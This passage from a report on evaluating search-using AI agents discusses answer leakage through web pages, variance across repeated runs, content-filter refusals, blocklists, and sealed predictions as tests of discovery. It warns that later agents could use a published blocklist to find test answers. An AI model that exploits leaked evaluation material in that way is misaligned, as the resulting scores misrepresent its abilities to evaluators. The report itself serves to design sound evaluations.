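The result depends a lot on which pages the software removes. Removing pages about unrelated subjects won't hurt the agents' performance and may improve it, since Xie and colleagues' agents did better without misleading pages. The removed pages should be as useful as the blocked ones, apart from the answer those contain. Close matches may be hard to find, because a page that leaks the answer is often the most relevant one in the search results.

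Detecting small differences between conditions also requires many runs. Tu and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra five more times on each of 29 tasks, and its scores on the same task had a standard deviation of 0.15. With that much variation, if each condition were run once on each of 100 tasks, the difference between two conditions would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.04 (1.96 × 0.15 × √2 ÷ √100). Measuring a loss of 0.05 with any precision in a fourth condition would need several runs per task.

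### Choosing a design to fit the claim

To show that one model is better than another, an evaluator should keep everything else the same. The easiest way is to give every model the same fixed corpus and search software. The questions should come from after the newest model's knowledge cutoff. If they don't, the evaluator should report each model's no-tools score beside its main result. Zhu and colleagues recommend concluding only that one model outperformed the other under the stated configuration.

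The evaluator should report the date and version of the document collection, the search software, the scorer, the limits on time and cost, and the variation between repeated runs. The evaluator should also count refusals separately. Zhu and colleagues point out that a provider's content filter can reject a request before the model produces anything, and a simple accuracy score counts this as a wrong answer. They also suggest running a few of the same models on both versions of the collection when it changes, to see how much the scores shift.

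If the test uses a filter instead of a fixed corpus, the evaluator should also report how many items were blocked for each model, because a model that relies more on the blocked sources will lose more. The evaluator should state which rule blocked each item and have people check a sample of both the blocked and the passed items. The full logs and blocklist should go to auditors but not be published online, because later agents can use the blocklist to find the answers.

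Discovery requires an answer that nobody could look up, such as an unpublished result or the outcome of an experiment that nobody has run yet. In *rTaste* (2026), an agent commits to five experiments. Before the evaluators run them, the agent loses access to its tools, estimates the probability of a specified event in each experiment, and ranks the experiments by how worthwhile they are. But accurate probabilities alone would not demonstrate discovery, because an agent could propose experiments with obvious outcomes.

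A test that divides existing papers by date is weaker evidence of discovery than a sealed prediction, which forecasters fix before the outcome. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) describes ForeSci as a retrospective split of this kind. The closest case it found to a sealed prediction that was later judged was a method for spotting new research topics. The method's developers set its criteria using data from 2017 to 2021 and tested them on data from 2023 to 2025. It had a precision of 27%, twice the base rate of 13.5%, and a recall of 63%. The developers have also published five predictions for 2026 to 2028, which anyone will be able to check.

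To support a claim of discovery, the evaluator should above all report when the agent submitted its answer, when the result first existed, and who knew it in between. The evaluator should also release the search logs once the result is public, and give a no-tools score to show how easy the answer was to guess. If a date-limited search is the only practical option, the evaluator should check the text of the pages as well as their dates.

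To predict how useful an agent will be in practice, the evaluator should give it the same tools and web access that users have, with nothing blocked. The evaluator should report the date of each run, save copies of the pages the agent read, and state how often the agent found an existing answer. Experts should judge whether the final answer is correct and whether it credits the source.

If every question in a test has a published answer, the open score says little about questions that nobody has answered. An evaluator who also has a restricted score can make a rough estimate for a mixture of the two. If *s* is the share of users' questions that someone has already answered, then

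expected accuracy = s × open score + (1 − s) × restricted score

With the invented scores of 75% and 40%, an agent would answer about 68% of questions correctly if four in five already had a published answer, and 47% if one in five did. Both figures may be slightly low, because the restriction behind the 40% score also blocks harmless pages that real users could read.
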